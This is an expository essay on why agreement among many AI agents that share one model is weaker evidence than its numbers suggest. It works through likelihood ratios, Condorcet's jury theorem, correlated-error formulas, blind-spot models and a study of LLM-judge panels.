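# How shared errors among AI agents weaken consensus as evidence

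## Why agreement counts as evidence

People routinely treat agreement as a sign that something is true or good. A patient trusts a diagnosis more once a second doctor has reached it, and a shopper who finds 900 favourable reviews of a kettle concludes that it is a good kettle. But if most of those reviews were written by AI agents that all run on one model, they are weaker evidence than the shopper thinks, though the kettle may still be good. To see how much weaker, it helps to know why 900 reviews are normally better evidence than one.

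A language model, or just "model", is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. An AI agent is a language model that someone has set up to act with some autonomy, for example to post, review, vote or trade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents in its glossary as systems that use tools and pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". Aggregate opinion is any summary of many judgements, such as a star rating, a vote share, an average forecast or a market price. Reducing many judgements to one figure is convenient, but it also hides where they came from.

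### One witness, then nine

Take a yes-or-no claim, say that the kettle will last two years, and a witness who is right 70% of the time whichever answer is the true one. If the claim is true, the witness says yes with probability 0.7. If it is false, the witness says yes by mistake with probability 0.3. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 7 to 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule for using it, a version of Bayes' theorem:

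posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. After hearing one such witness, someone who thought the claim as likely as not should put it at 7 to 3, or 70%. Someone who gave it one chance in a hundred should move only to a little over 2%.

If nine such witnesses all say yes and are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Independent means, for now, that nothing leads them astray together. Seven-thirds to the ninth power is about 2,050, so the evidence favours the claim by about 2,050 to 1. The sceptic who began by giving the claim a 1% chance should now give it about 95%.

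That number comes from comparing two probabilities. If the claim is true, the chance that all nine say yes is 0.7 to the ninth power, or only about 4%. If the claim is false, all nine have to make the same mistake separately, which has a chance of about one in 50,000. The agreement is strong evidence only because it is so unlikely to happen by error. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* makes the same point about witnesses who all name Smith as the criminal, noting that their agreement would be rather surprising if they were lying.

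The same arithmetic covers split verdicts. A witness who says no contributes 3 to 7, which exactly cancels one yes, so six against three is worth as much as three against none, about 13 to 1. A witness who is right half the time contributes a ratio of 1, and so do nine such witnesses together. Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, trace to the philosopher C. I. Lewis the thesis that agreement among independent items of evidence adds nothing unless each item has some credibility of its own. The praise of a reviewer who likes every kettle has no such credibility because, however warm, it is just as probable for a bad kettle as for a good one.

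Multiplying probabilities is legitimate only if the witnesses are independent, and courts have heard evidence that ignored this condition. Sally Clark, a British mother, lost one infant son in 1996 and another in 1998. At her trial, the paediatrician Roy Meadow put the chance of a cot death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543, multiplied that figure by itself, and told the court that the chance of two was 1 in 73 million. But genetic or environmental factors may predispose a family to such deaths, which would make a second death much more likely after a first. The court convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal eventually reversed the conviction. In Los Angeles in the 1960s, a prosecutor had a mathematician multiply the frequencies of a beard, a moustache, a ponytail and a few other features to argue that only one couple in 12 million would match the description of two robbers. California's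 Supreme Court overturned that conviction too, partly because the features weren't independent, since men with beards often have moustaches.

### Majorities

Most aggregate opinion is less tidy than nine witnesses in unison. What people usually see is that more voters or reviewers came down on one side than on the other. The classic result about majorities is due to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. Suppose N people vote on a question with two possible answers, N is odd, each voter has the same probability p of being right, and their being right or wrong is independent. Then the probability that the majority is right is

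$$P = \sum_{k=m}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{N-k}$$

where m is the smallest number of votes that makes a majority. The formula adds up every way in which at least m voters can be right.

The majority of three jurors who are each right 60% of the time can be right in four ways: all three are right, or exactly one of the three is wrong. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) explains the calculation, which multiplies the individual probabilities within each case and then adds the results. The total is about 65%, slightly better than a single juror. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On average, 60 or 61 of them vote correctly. The majority is wrong only if that number falls to 50 or below, which happens about one time in fifty when the voters are independent.

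Condorcet's theorem generalizes this pattern. If voters are independent and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of one coin that is biased towards the truth. If the bias is 60%, the share of correct tosses approaches 60% as the number of tosses grows, and after many tosses it will almost never be under half.

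All the theorem's conditions matter. If voters are each right only 40% of the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Unequal competence can also make a majority less reliable than its best member. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

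Taken at face value, the theorem implies that a large enough electorate is practically certain to get a factual question right, which nobody believes about real electorates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that philosophers might treat such results as arguments against the premises behind them. That seems right. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must not hold for actual voters, and independence is the most likely to fail, since voters draw on much of the same evidence.

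### Averages

Averaging numerical guesses works differently, because hardly anyone in the crowd has to be right. The standard example is the statistician Francis Galton's study of a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the best guesses. Galton analysed the 787 usable cards in *Vox Populi* (1907). He took the median, or middle guess, as the crowd's judgement, reasoning that a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. He reported a median of 1,207 lb against a true weight of 1,198 lb.

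Galton's figures for the median guess and the ox's weight were both slightly off. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the median was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. The mean guess was also 1,197 lb, although only one competitor had guessed the exact weight and half of the guesses were below 1,162 lb or above 1,236 lb.

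Each guess can be split into three parts: the true weight, an error that everybody shares, and an error peculiar to the guesser. Averaging leaves the true weight unchanged and shrinks the individual errors, because overestimates offset underestimates. If those errors are independent, the typical error of the average is the typical error of one guess divided by the square root of the number of guesses. The guesses in Plymouth had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of about 62 lb, and 62 divided by the square root of 787 is about 2.2. Even under ideal conditions, the mean should have missed by a pound or two, so hitting the weight exactly took some luck.

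Averaging does not remove an error that all the guessers share. If the organisers had put up a sign giving the live ox's weight, and the sign had been wrong by 100 lb, visitors who all worked from it would have produced guesses clustered just as neatly around a wrong figure. The spread of the guesses would not have revealed the mistake. In Plymouth the shared error happened to be close to zero, and Galton thought the conditions had helped, because the guessers were "uninfluenced by oratory", the fee discouraged jokers and the prize encouraged effort. The small shared error in this one contest doesn't carry over to crowds in general.

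The famous ox is a single example, so we shouldn't rely on it too heavily. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (an LLM is a large language model), cites recent large-scale analyses of professional human forecasters, in which a simple mean or median often beats a randomly chosen forecaster by only a modest margin. On this view, crowds may owe part of their reputation to people remembering the striking successes.

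### Evidence of facts and evidence of opinion

In the examples so far, the crowd could be right or wrong, because the ox has a weight and the kettle either lasts two years or doesn't. But people also use consensus as evidence of what a population thinks or wants, which is a different inference. If 70% of a kettle's buyers find it pleasant to use, it makes little sense to ask whether they are correct, because their opinion is what the shopper wanted to know.

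Often nobody has settled which of the two purposes a vote serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that the question in a presidential election might be who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Hawthorne, in an essay on jury theorems, argues for the first reading in at least some cases, where the ballot is meant to find out which policy is better. That reading requires people to vote their own best judgement and not simply follow a bloc or faction. Star ratings are just as unclear, because they mix reports that the handle broke with reports that the colour is nice.

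The two inferences rest on different assumptions about the crowd. Suppose everyone in a town gets their news from one radio station and, as a result, supports the same candidate for mayor. The town's agreement is little better than the station's opinion as evidence that the candidate is the best one. A poll can still show what the town thinks, because the residents do hold that view, wherever they got it. The respondents need to belong to the town, report their own views and resemble the people the pollster didn't reach, but they don't need to have formed those views separately.

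Agreement among reviews can be evidence about a product or about what buyers think of it, and shared models weaken each kind of evidence differently. If a model tends to overrate a certain kind of kettle, every agent running on it may make the same mistake, and adding more of those agents won't correct it. When the question is what buyers think, the problem is that the reviews may not come from buyers at all. An agent's flawless test of the kettle could show whether it leaks, but not whether people enjoy owning it. An agent might also write on behalf of a real buyer but fill in opinions the buyer never expressed. If many agents fill the gaps in the same way, buyers will look more unanimous than they are.

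Either of the two problems can also occur without the other. Agents that only pass on their owners' verdicts don't distort a survey of those owners, even if they all run on the same model. And a varied set of agents with independent errors could provide good evidence about the kettle without representing anyone's views.

### Several copies of the same newspaper

In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses someone who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to check by picturing the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that "justification consists in appealing to something independent", and that a remembered page can't confirm a remembered time unless there is some way to test the memory of the page. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

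Likelihood ratios show why extra copies of the same newspaper add almost no evidence. If the paper is right 70% of the time, the first copy has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3. Once the buyer has read it, the second copy is certain to carry the same story whether or not the story is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1. At most, it rules out a smudge or misprint in the first. Nine copies therefore still give 7 to 3, while nine independent papers carrying the same story would give 2,050 to 1. Nine hundred copies also give 7 to 3, but a reader who treated them as independent would calculate odds with more than 300 digits.

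No one counts copies of the same newspaper as separate evidence, because they all have the same title printed across the top. But a shopper looking at a kettle with 900 reviews by agents that run on one model sees 900 different names. These agents aren't exact copies of one another, because their operators may give them different instructions or information, and the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Their reviews are worth something between one opinion and 900, and the shopper can't tell from the star rating where in that range they fall.

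## What kind of independence the inference needs

Nine reliable witnesses are strong evidence only if nothing leads them astray together. The exact form of that requirement is conditional independence: once the truth is fixed, learning one agent's answer tells you nothing more about another's. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, states it as two conditions on a pair of believers, Beth and Chad. If the claim is true, learning that Beth believes it must leave the probability that Chad believes it unchanged. If the claim is false, the same must hold. Writing H for the claim, and B and C for Beth's and Chad's believing it:

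$$P(C \mid B, H) = P(C \mid H) \quad\text{and}\quad P(C \mid B, \neg H) = P(C \mid \neg H)$$

Independence has to be tested with the truth held fixed, because accurate people often agree simply by being right. If Beth and Chad each answer five-sixths of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, they must agree on at least two-thirds of them, even if they have nothing in common except being good at logic. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with the point that even slightly reliable sources fail the simpler test, which requires that one opinion carry no information about the other.

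A high rate of agreement is poor evidence of dependence. Two AI agents that are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of yes-or-no questions if their errors are independent, and on 100% if they always err together. On the questions the first agent gets wrong, the second is also wrong 5% of the time if their errors are independent, and every time if they always err together. Dependence therefore shows up much more clearly in the errors than in the overall agreement, but identifying the errors requires knowing the correct answers.

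### Contact, disagreement and style

Opinions can be dependent even if the people who hold them have never spoken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems calls it a "tempting mistake" to assume otherwise. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the voters may still have read the same witness reports, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room.

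Barnett's example is about telling the sex of chickens. Dawn does it by watching how a chicken moves its head. Millions of other people watch how it struts, and they may all have discovered that method separately. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. A chicken walks past, and Dawn judges it female while the millions judge it male. An onlooker should think either sex equally likely, because two equally reliable methods have disagreed. Without Dawn's judgment, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, whether one person or several million had used the strut method.

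Disagreement doesn't establish independence either. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die before each question, copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, and writes down the opposite if he does. They disagree on one question in six. If Beth is right five-sixths of the time, Chad is right 72% of the time, but someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. Random variation in a language model's output can likewise make agents disagree for reasons unrelated to the question.

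Differences in style are an even weaker sign of independence. One review can be curt and another chatty even though both reviewers would have reached the same verdict on a bad kettle. Identical views don't make people dependent, either. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the philosophical debate, Alves and Posselt cite the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's point that people can hold exactly the same political opinion on completely different evidence.

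Agreement can be stronger evidence when agents tend to err on different questions than when their errors are conditionally independent. Suppose Beth and Chad have complementary skills, so that each is still wrong on a sixth of the questions but they are never wrong on the same one. When they agree, they are certain to be right. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) describes an intelligence agency that is watching two men and knows they will meet if, and only if, both leave home at noon. A different agent watches each man and predicts a meeting if that man goes out. When there is no meeting, at least one man has stayed in, so two careful observers can't both wrongly predict one. Their opinions aren't independent given the truth, but this dependence makes a joint prediction of a meeting stronger evidence. Dependence weakens the inference when it makes agents more likely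 to be wrong together.

### The argument

The case against taking the agreement of similar agents at face value has three premises.

1. Agreement supports a claim only so far as the agents would agree less if the claim were false.
2. Agents with a shared blind spot would agree anyway on questions inside it.
3. An outside reader usually can't tell which questions those are.

The agents' agreement therefore supports the claim less than the number of agreeing agents suggests. This doesn't mean that the agreement is worthless or that the claim is probably false.

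### The guru's followers

The first premise is the likelihood ratio in words, and Goldman's paper contains the standard proof of it. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and asks whether a novice should be more confident of the guru's view because many people share it. Let X be the guru's believing a claim H, and Y a follower's believing it. The likelihood ratio of the two beliefs together is

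$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The first fraction measures how strongly the guru's opinion alone supports H. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether or not H is true, so the second fraction is 1 divided by 1, and the follower adds no evidence. If he agrees only 80% of the time, whether H is true or false, the fraction is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". His agreement adds nothing however reliable he is, and a blind follower is exactly as reliable as his guru.

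The best objection to Goldman's principle comes from Coady (2006), who argues in *When experts disagree* that it is "not in general true". As Alves and Posselt recount it, his example is a group of people who believe whatever a certain meteorologist forecasts. They may know little about weather and still be good judges of meteorologists. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record trust him, a stranger who doesn't know it has reason to trust him more.

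Coady is right about that stranger, but the case fits the first premise. A forecaster who is wrong about tomorrow is more likely to be a bad forecaster, and bad forecasters attract fewer discerning followers. So from the stranger's point of view, there would probably have been less agreement if the forecast were false. Barnett separates a follower's judgment that a source is reliable from the follower's repetition of what the source says. Suppose Chad checks that Beth is good at logic and decides to copy her in the exam, but falls ill and misses it. His good opinion of Beth still supports her answers. If he had taken the exam and copied her answers, the copies would have added no further support.

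For AI agents, this means that a model's popularity can be some evidence of its quality, provided the operators who chose it tested it and didn't just pick the cheapest. But they chose it before anyone asked about this kettle, so a reader who already knows how good the model is learns nothing more from their choice. Each operator's choice is also only one endorsement of the model, even if the agents review fifty kettles.

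Lackey raised a different objection to the principle in 2013. She distinguished followers who use their own judgement, by assessing the source and watching for contrary evidence, from those who merely repeat what they hear. In her view, followers who use their own judgement add support even if their belief rests entirely on someone else's. Those who merely repeat add none, but she thought their irrationality was enough to explain this. They aren't the intellectual equals of the people they copy, so a principle about equals doesn't apply to them.

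Barnett's chicken case answers the second half of this well. The millions who watch the strut are all rational and all as reliable as Dawn, yet they still count as one opinion, so irrationality can't be the reason. On Barnett's explanation, a second opinion depends completely on a first if an outsider, before hearing either, could be certain of the second given the first. This also preserves what was right in Lackey's view. A follower who might have rejected the answer is not fully predictable, so the follower's agreement can be informative. A follower who appears to check answers but never changes any adds no more evidence than a follower who simply repeats them.

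### Blind spots that outsiders can't see

The second premise is nearly true by definition, since a shared blind spot is a class of questions on which many agents give the same wrong answer for the same reason. Suppose a model treats a long specification sheet as a sign of quality. Agents running on it will praise a bad kettle with a long sheet as readily as a good one, so their praise has a likelihood ratio of 1 for kettles with long sheets.

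Agents on one model can still disagree, but their dissent helps a reader only if its rate depends on whether the kettle is good. If a fifth of the agents pan any kettle with a long sheet, 900 reviews will split about 720 to 180 whether the kettle is good or bad. If instead a fifth pan the good ones and two-fifths pan the bad ones, a reader who knew both rates could learn from the split, but a reader who simply goes with the majority would still buy the bad kettle.

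The third premise is the most open to doubt, but Goldman's discussion of bias gives a reason to believe it. A novice can often find out that one expert has a financial interest in the answer. A bias shared by a whole discipline is much harder to detect, because the other experts the novice might consult have it too. The same difficulty arises when someone asks a second agent on the same model whether the first has a blind spot.

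John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman in correspondence that if we know of no connection between two experts, we may assume by default that their opinions are independent, and keep counting how many experts agree until someone shows otherwise. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often take their views, directly or indirectly, from a common third party, and that novices can know this. His reply is even stronger for AI agents, because a reader who knows that many agents run on a few models has a positive reason to expect shared errors, even without knowing which agent runs on which model.

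Track records give a better reason to doubt the third premise. Goldman thinks they may be a novice's best evidence, since claims that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which ordinary people there will be able to confirm that day. Similarly, people can check after two years whether a kettle has lasted, and someone who kept the old reviews could see which kinds of kettle the agents had misjudged together. That would make the third premise false for those kinds. But people mostly turn to consensus on questions that nobody has settled yet, and the record of settled questions helps only if the new one resembles them, so the "usually" in the premise seems about right.

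If a reader doesn't know where the agents' shared blind spots are, any unanimous verdict could be wrong because of one. Adding more agents of the same kind doesn't reduce that risk, and how strongly their agreement supports the verdict depends on how common the blind spots are.

### Majorities with a common cause

In its usual modern form, Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that votes are independent given the truth. This is a demanding condition. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that it requires that no vote influence another and that the truth be the only thing that affects more than one vote. In their example, sunny weather makes jurors view a defendant more favorably. Even given that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit makes it more likely that the weather is sunny, and therefore that the next juror will also acquit.

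Their remedy is to hold fixed the whole "problem" facing a group, which they define as the truth together with every common cause of the votes, such as the weather, the witness reports and the laboratory tests. As long as the voters don't influence one another, their votes will normally be independent once the problem is fixed.

Fixing the common causes of the votes repairs the independence assumption but weakens the other assumption, that voters are more often right than wrong. The average juror may do better than chance over all trials, but not in trials where every witness is lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this conflict a "fundamental tension". The more common causes we fix to make the votes independent, the more certain it becomes that most voters will go wrong on some of the resulting problems.

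Dietrich and Spiekermann divide problems into easy ones, which each voter gets right with some probability p above one half, and hard ones, which each voter gets right with probability 1 − p. For example, deciding whether a woman is pregnant is a hard problem for a team of doctors if her test has given a rare false negative. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that as the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy.

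Suppose 80% of problems are easy, and each voter is right 70% of the time on easy problems and 30% of the time on hard ones. A single voter is then right 62% of the time overall. A majority of 101 voters is right about 80% of the time, because it is almost always right on easy problems and almost always wrong on hard ones, and a majority of a million does no better. Putting 62% into Condorcet's formula would wrongly predict that the majority of 101 is right more than 99% of the time.

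In this example the crowd beats the individual, but Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that this can fail when easy and hard problems aren't mirror images. Suppose voters are right 95% of the time on easy problems, which make up 60% of the total, and 45% of the time on the rest. One voter is right 75% of the time. The majority in a very large group is right only 60% of the time, because a slight individual tendency to err on hard problems makes the majority almost certain to err on them. Larger groups still do better if voters have what the encyclopedia entry calls a tendency to competence, which requires, for instance, that they are 55% reliable at least as often as they are 45% reliable. The companion paper *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises* sums up the corrected view of large crowds as "fallible but better than small groups".

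An earlier model, in Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), makes the common cause explicit. Jurors see a shared body of evidence about the crime, not the crime itself, and their votes are independent given that evidence. Adding jurors makes the verdict more likely to match what the evidence suggests but can't correct misleading evidence, so the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Depending on the court's standard, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

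### Hard cases

Few real pairs of opinions are as simple as a guru and a follower. Two doctors might reach the same diagnosis separately but have trained at the same medical school. Barnett describes a similar case, in which a teacher explains some topics well and others confusingly, so the students tend to get the same problems wrong. Suppose the school taught half of medicine so well that its graduates never err there, and the other half so confusingly that each graduate independently gets a third of the cases wrong. Each doctor is then right about 83% of the time. If the two agree on a yes-or-no diagnosis for which both answers were equally likely beforehand, they are right about 93% of the time, compared with 96% for two equally good doctors whose errors are independent.

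So the shared training does this patient little harm. It would do much more if the school had taught five-sixths of medicine correctly and the rest wrongly, and its graduates all did as they were taught. Then a hundred doctors would be no better than one, because they would all make the same mistakes, whereas students who are taught confusingly make mistakes independently. A doctor from another school would help with either problem, but not if all the doctors relied on the same faulty blood test.

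Suppose two agents run on the same model, but one reads a laboratory report on a kettle and the other reads two years of warranty claims, and both conclude that the kettle lasts. Their agreement counts as nearly two independent opinions if the main risk was that one of the documents would mislead, but as no more than one if the main risk was that the model would rate kettles favorably whatever it read. The origin of the documents also matters, since two articles based on one press release count as a single document.

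With two different models and one document, the situation is reversed. Lackey thought that two experts who separately rely on the same new book give a novice more reason to believe its claim than one would, because each brings some expertise to reading it. That is true, but the gain is limited. Suppose the document points to the right answer 90% of the time, and each model separately interprets it correctly 95% of the time. One model's answer is then right 86% of the time. If two models agree, the figure rises to just under 90%. Agreement from more models can't raise it above 90%, because it helps rule out misreadings but not errors in the document itself.

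The last case is a follower who would have noticed a gross error. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answers but has an even chance of finding and correcting any mistake, and Beth is again right five-sixths of the time. When they agree, the answer is right about 91% of the time, compared with 83% for a blind copier and 96% for an independent thinker.

The value of additional followers depends on which mistakes they catch. If each of nine followers has an independent 50% chance of catching any given mistake, their unanimous agreement with Beth makes her answer more than 99.9% likely to be right. If instead half of Beth's mistakes are obvious ones that every follower would notice and half are subtle ones that none would, the first follower's agreement raises the probability that she is right to 91%, and the other eight add nothing. Agents that run on the same model and check each other's work may well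 catch and miss the same mistakes, as in the second case.

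## How much a correlated crowd is worth

For numerical estimates, such as guesses at the weight of an ox, a simple formula gives a correlated crowd's effective number of opinions. This is the number of independent opinions whose average would be as precise as the crowd's. For 900 similar agents, it lies between 1 and 900.

### Averages with correlated errors

Suppose n people each estimate a quantity. Over many such quantities, each person's errors average zero and have variance σ² (the average squared error). Let ρ be the error correlation, which measures how strongly one person's being wrong goes with another's being wrong, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). The variance of the sum of their errors has n terms of σ², one per person, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of people. The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is that total divided by n²:

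$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of opinions:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of independent agents is n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. For values of ρ in between, it rises towards 1/ρ as the crowd grows but never exceeds it.

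| Error correlation | 9 opinions | 100 opinions | 900 opinions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Even a weak correlation between errors makes the mean of a large crowd much less accurate. If the 787 guesses in Plymouth had typically been off by 62 lb, with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, their mean would have been about as accurate as the mean of 10 independent guesses. It would typically have missed by about 20 lb, compared with 2 lb if the errors had been independent.

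The ceiling exists because averaging shrinks individual errors but not shared ones. The variance of the average equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n, and only the second term falls as people join.

The formula comes from survey research, where interviewing twenty households in one village gives less information than interviewing twenty in different villages. Lynn and Gabler credit the expression in the denominator, which is the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance, to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, applied the idea to experts and showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They called the upper bounds on its precision "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, also found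 the result surprising and said that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

### What the formula doesn't cover

The derivation assumes that all members are equally accurate and that the crowd takes a plain average. Correlations can differ between pairs, because using their mean gives the same variance. But when some members are more accurate or less redundant than others, a weighted average can do better than a plain one.

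The formula also assumes that errors average zero. A scale that reads 10 lb heavy at every livestock show adds the same 10 lb to everyone's estimate. Because that error never varies, it doesn't raise the correlation between estimates, so the formula could count the crowd as n independent opinions even though the crowd's average is 10 lb too high.

The formula's most important limit here is that it describes averages and doesn't determine how often a majority is right. In the earlier discussion of easy and hard problems, the crowd's members were right 95% of the time on 60% of questions and 45% of the time on the rest. Suppose a second crowd's members are right 99.5% of the time on half of the questions and 50.5% of the time on the other half. In both crowds, an individual is right 75% of the time, the error correlation is 0.32, and the effective number of opinions can't exceed about 3.1.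 Yet with a million voters, the first crowd's majority is right 60% of the time and the second's is almost always right. This difference arises entirely from whether individuals are right slightly less or slightly more than half the time on the hard questions, which a correlation coefficient doesn't measure.

### A crowd with a blind spot

The strength of a correlated vote as evidence depends on how the agents' errors are shared. In a simple model, a yes-or-no question has probability b of falling in a shared blind spot, where every agent gets it wrong. Otherwise, each agent is independently right with probability p.

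Suppose first that a reader learns only that the majority said yes. If M is the probability that an independent majority is right, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{(1-b)\,M}{b + (1-b)(1-M)}$$

For nine agents with p = 0.7 and b = 0.05, M is about 90% and the ratio is about 6. For 101 agents, M is practically 1 and the ratio is (1 − b)/b, or 19, and it is still 19 for a million agents. Once the crowd is large enough to rule out ordinary bad luck, the majority can be wrong only because of the blind spot, and adding agents doesn't make the blind spot any rarer.

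A reader who sees the full tally can learn more, with an odd consequence. Suppose eight of the nine agents say yes and one says no. In this model a blind spot never produces a split, so the question must lie outside it. The ordinary arithmetic for independent witnesses applies, one no cancels one yes, and the likelihood ratio is seven-thirds to the seventh power, about 377. If all nine say yes, the ratio is

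$$\frac{(1-b)\,p^9}{b + (1-b)(1-p)^9} \approx \frac{0.0383}{0.0500} \approx 0.77$$

So the ninth yes turns strong evidence for the claim into slight evidence against it. Someone who began at even odds should end up about 43% confident that the claim is true.

This happens because nine agents who are each right 70% of the time rarely all agree. Outside the blind spot, all nine give the correct answer only about 4% of the time. Blind spots occur 5% of the time, so unanimity is more likely to come from a blind spot than from nine separate successes. The error correlation in this example is only about 0.10, which gives the nine agents an effective number of about five. Someone who knew only the effective number would not guess that unanimity was evidence against the answer.

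*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in laboratory tests and police line-ups. In its first example, archaeologists want to know whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. A test for a trace element in British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so they repeat it. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from workshops that added the element, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If every test comes back positive, confidence in a British origin peaks at about 95% after five tests, then falls back towards 50%, because a long run of positives suggests that the pot came from one of those workshops.

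For line-ups, Gunn and colleagues took error rates from experiments with eyewitnesses and assumed that a small share of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. If only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three. They connect this with a rule in the Talmud that the Sanhedrin, a court with 23 members in ordinary capital cases, had to acquit a defendant it unanimously found guilty.

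Their failures differ from the blind spot above. A biased line-up produces an identification whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, so unanimity loses its value but doesn't count against the claim. It would count against the claim only if the shared answer were systematically wrong. The model that praises any kettle with a long specification sheet fails in the same way as the line-up. If nine agents independently judge 95% of kettles and automatically say yes to the other 5%, their unanimous yes has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

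Gunn and colleagues also considered a failure that leaves the test less accurate but still somewhat informative. In that case, confidence falls as a failure becomes likely, then rises again once enough of the weaker results accumulate.

### When everyone is right together

The blind-spot model is unfair to AI agents in one respect. It lets them be wrong together but not right together, although many questions are easy enough for every agent to answer. Let a be the probability that all the agents are right for a shared reason. Unanimity among n agents then has the likelihood ratio

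$$\frac{a + (1-a-b)\,p^n}{b + (1-a-b)(1-p)^n}$$

which approaches a/b as n grows. The table gives the ratio for unanimous agents with p = 0.7, first if they are independent, then with blind spots on 5% of questions, then with those blind spots and shared successes on another 30%.

| Agents, all saying yes | Independent | 5% wrong together | 5% wrong and 30% right together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
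| 3 | 12.7 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 69 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 2,050 | 0.77 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 23 million | 0.015 | 6.0 |

A low rate of shared successes is enough to remove the paradox. With nine agents, unanimity stops counting against the claim once they are all right together on about 1.2% of questions. The strength of the evidence still has a ceiling, and in the last column three to five agents are enough to about reach it.

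The likelihood ratio of 377 for an eight-to-one split is also fragile, because it depends on no agent ever dissenting in a blind spot. If each agent still has a 10% chance of finding the right answer there, a blind spot can easily produce an eight-to-one majority for the wrong answer, and the ratio falls to about 7.5.

### Nine judges

How many errors models share in practice has to be measured. Researchers often use language models to judge other models' output, and put several on a panel hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families (groups of models from one developer or one base model). The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded.

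The main task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Kohli used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each already labelled by 100 people, and counted the most common human label as correct. Individual judges were right 64% to 72% of the time. Across the 36 pairs of judges, the error correlation ranged from 0.161 to 0.603 and averaged 0.391. With that average, the formula gives 2.18 effective votes for nine judges, compared with 1.96 for five. Adding more judges like these could not raise the total above about 2.6.

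The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. To estimate how accurate an independent panel would have been, Kohli simulated judges who made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates, but independently of one another. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, even though the simulation allowed for all the judges doing worse on items that had divided the human labellers. This allowance for difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap between the simulated and actual panels, or 13.5% with finer categories of difficulty.

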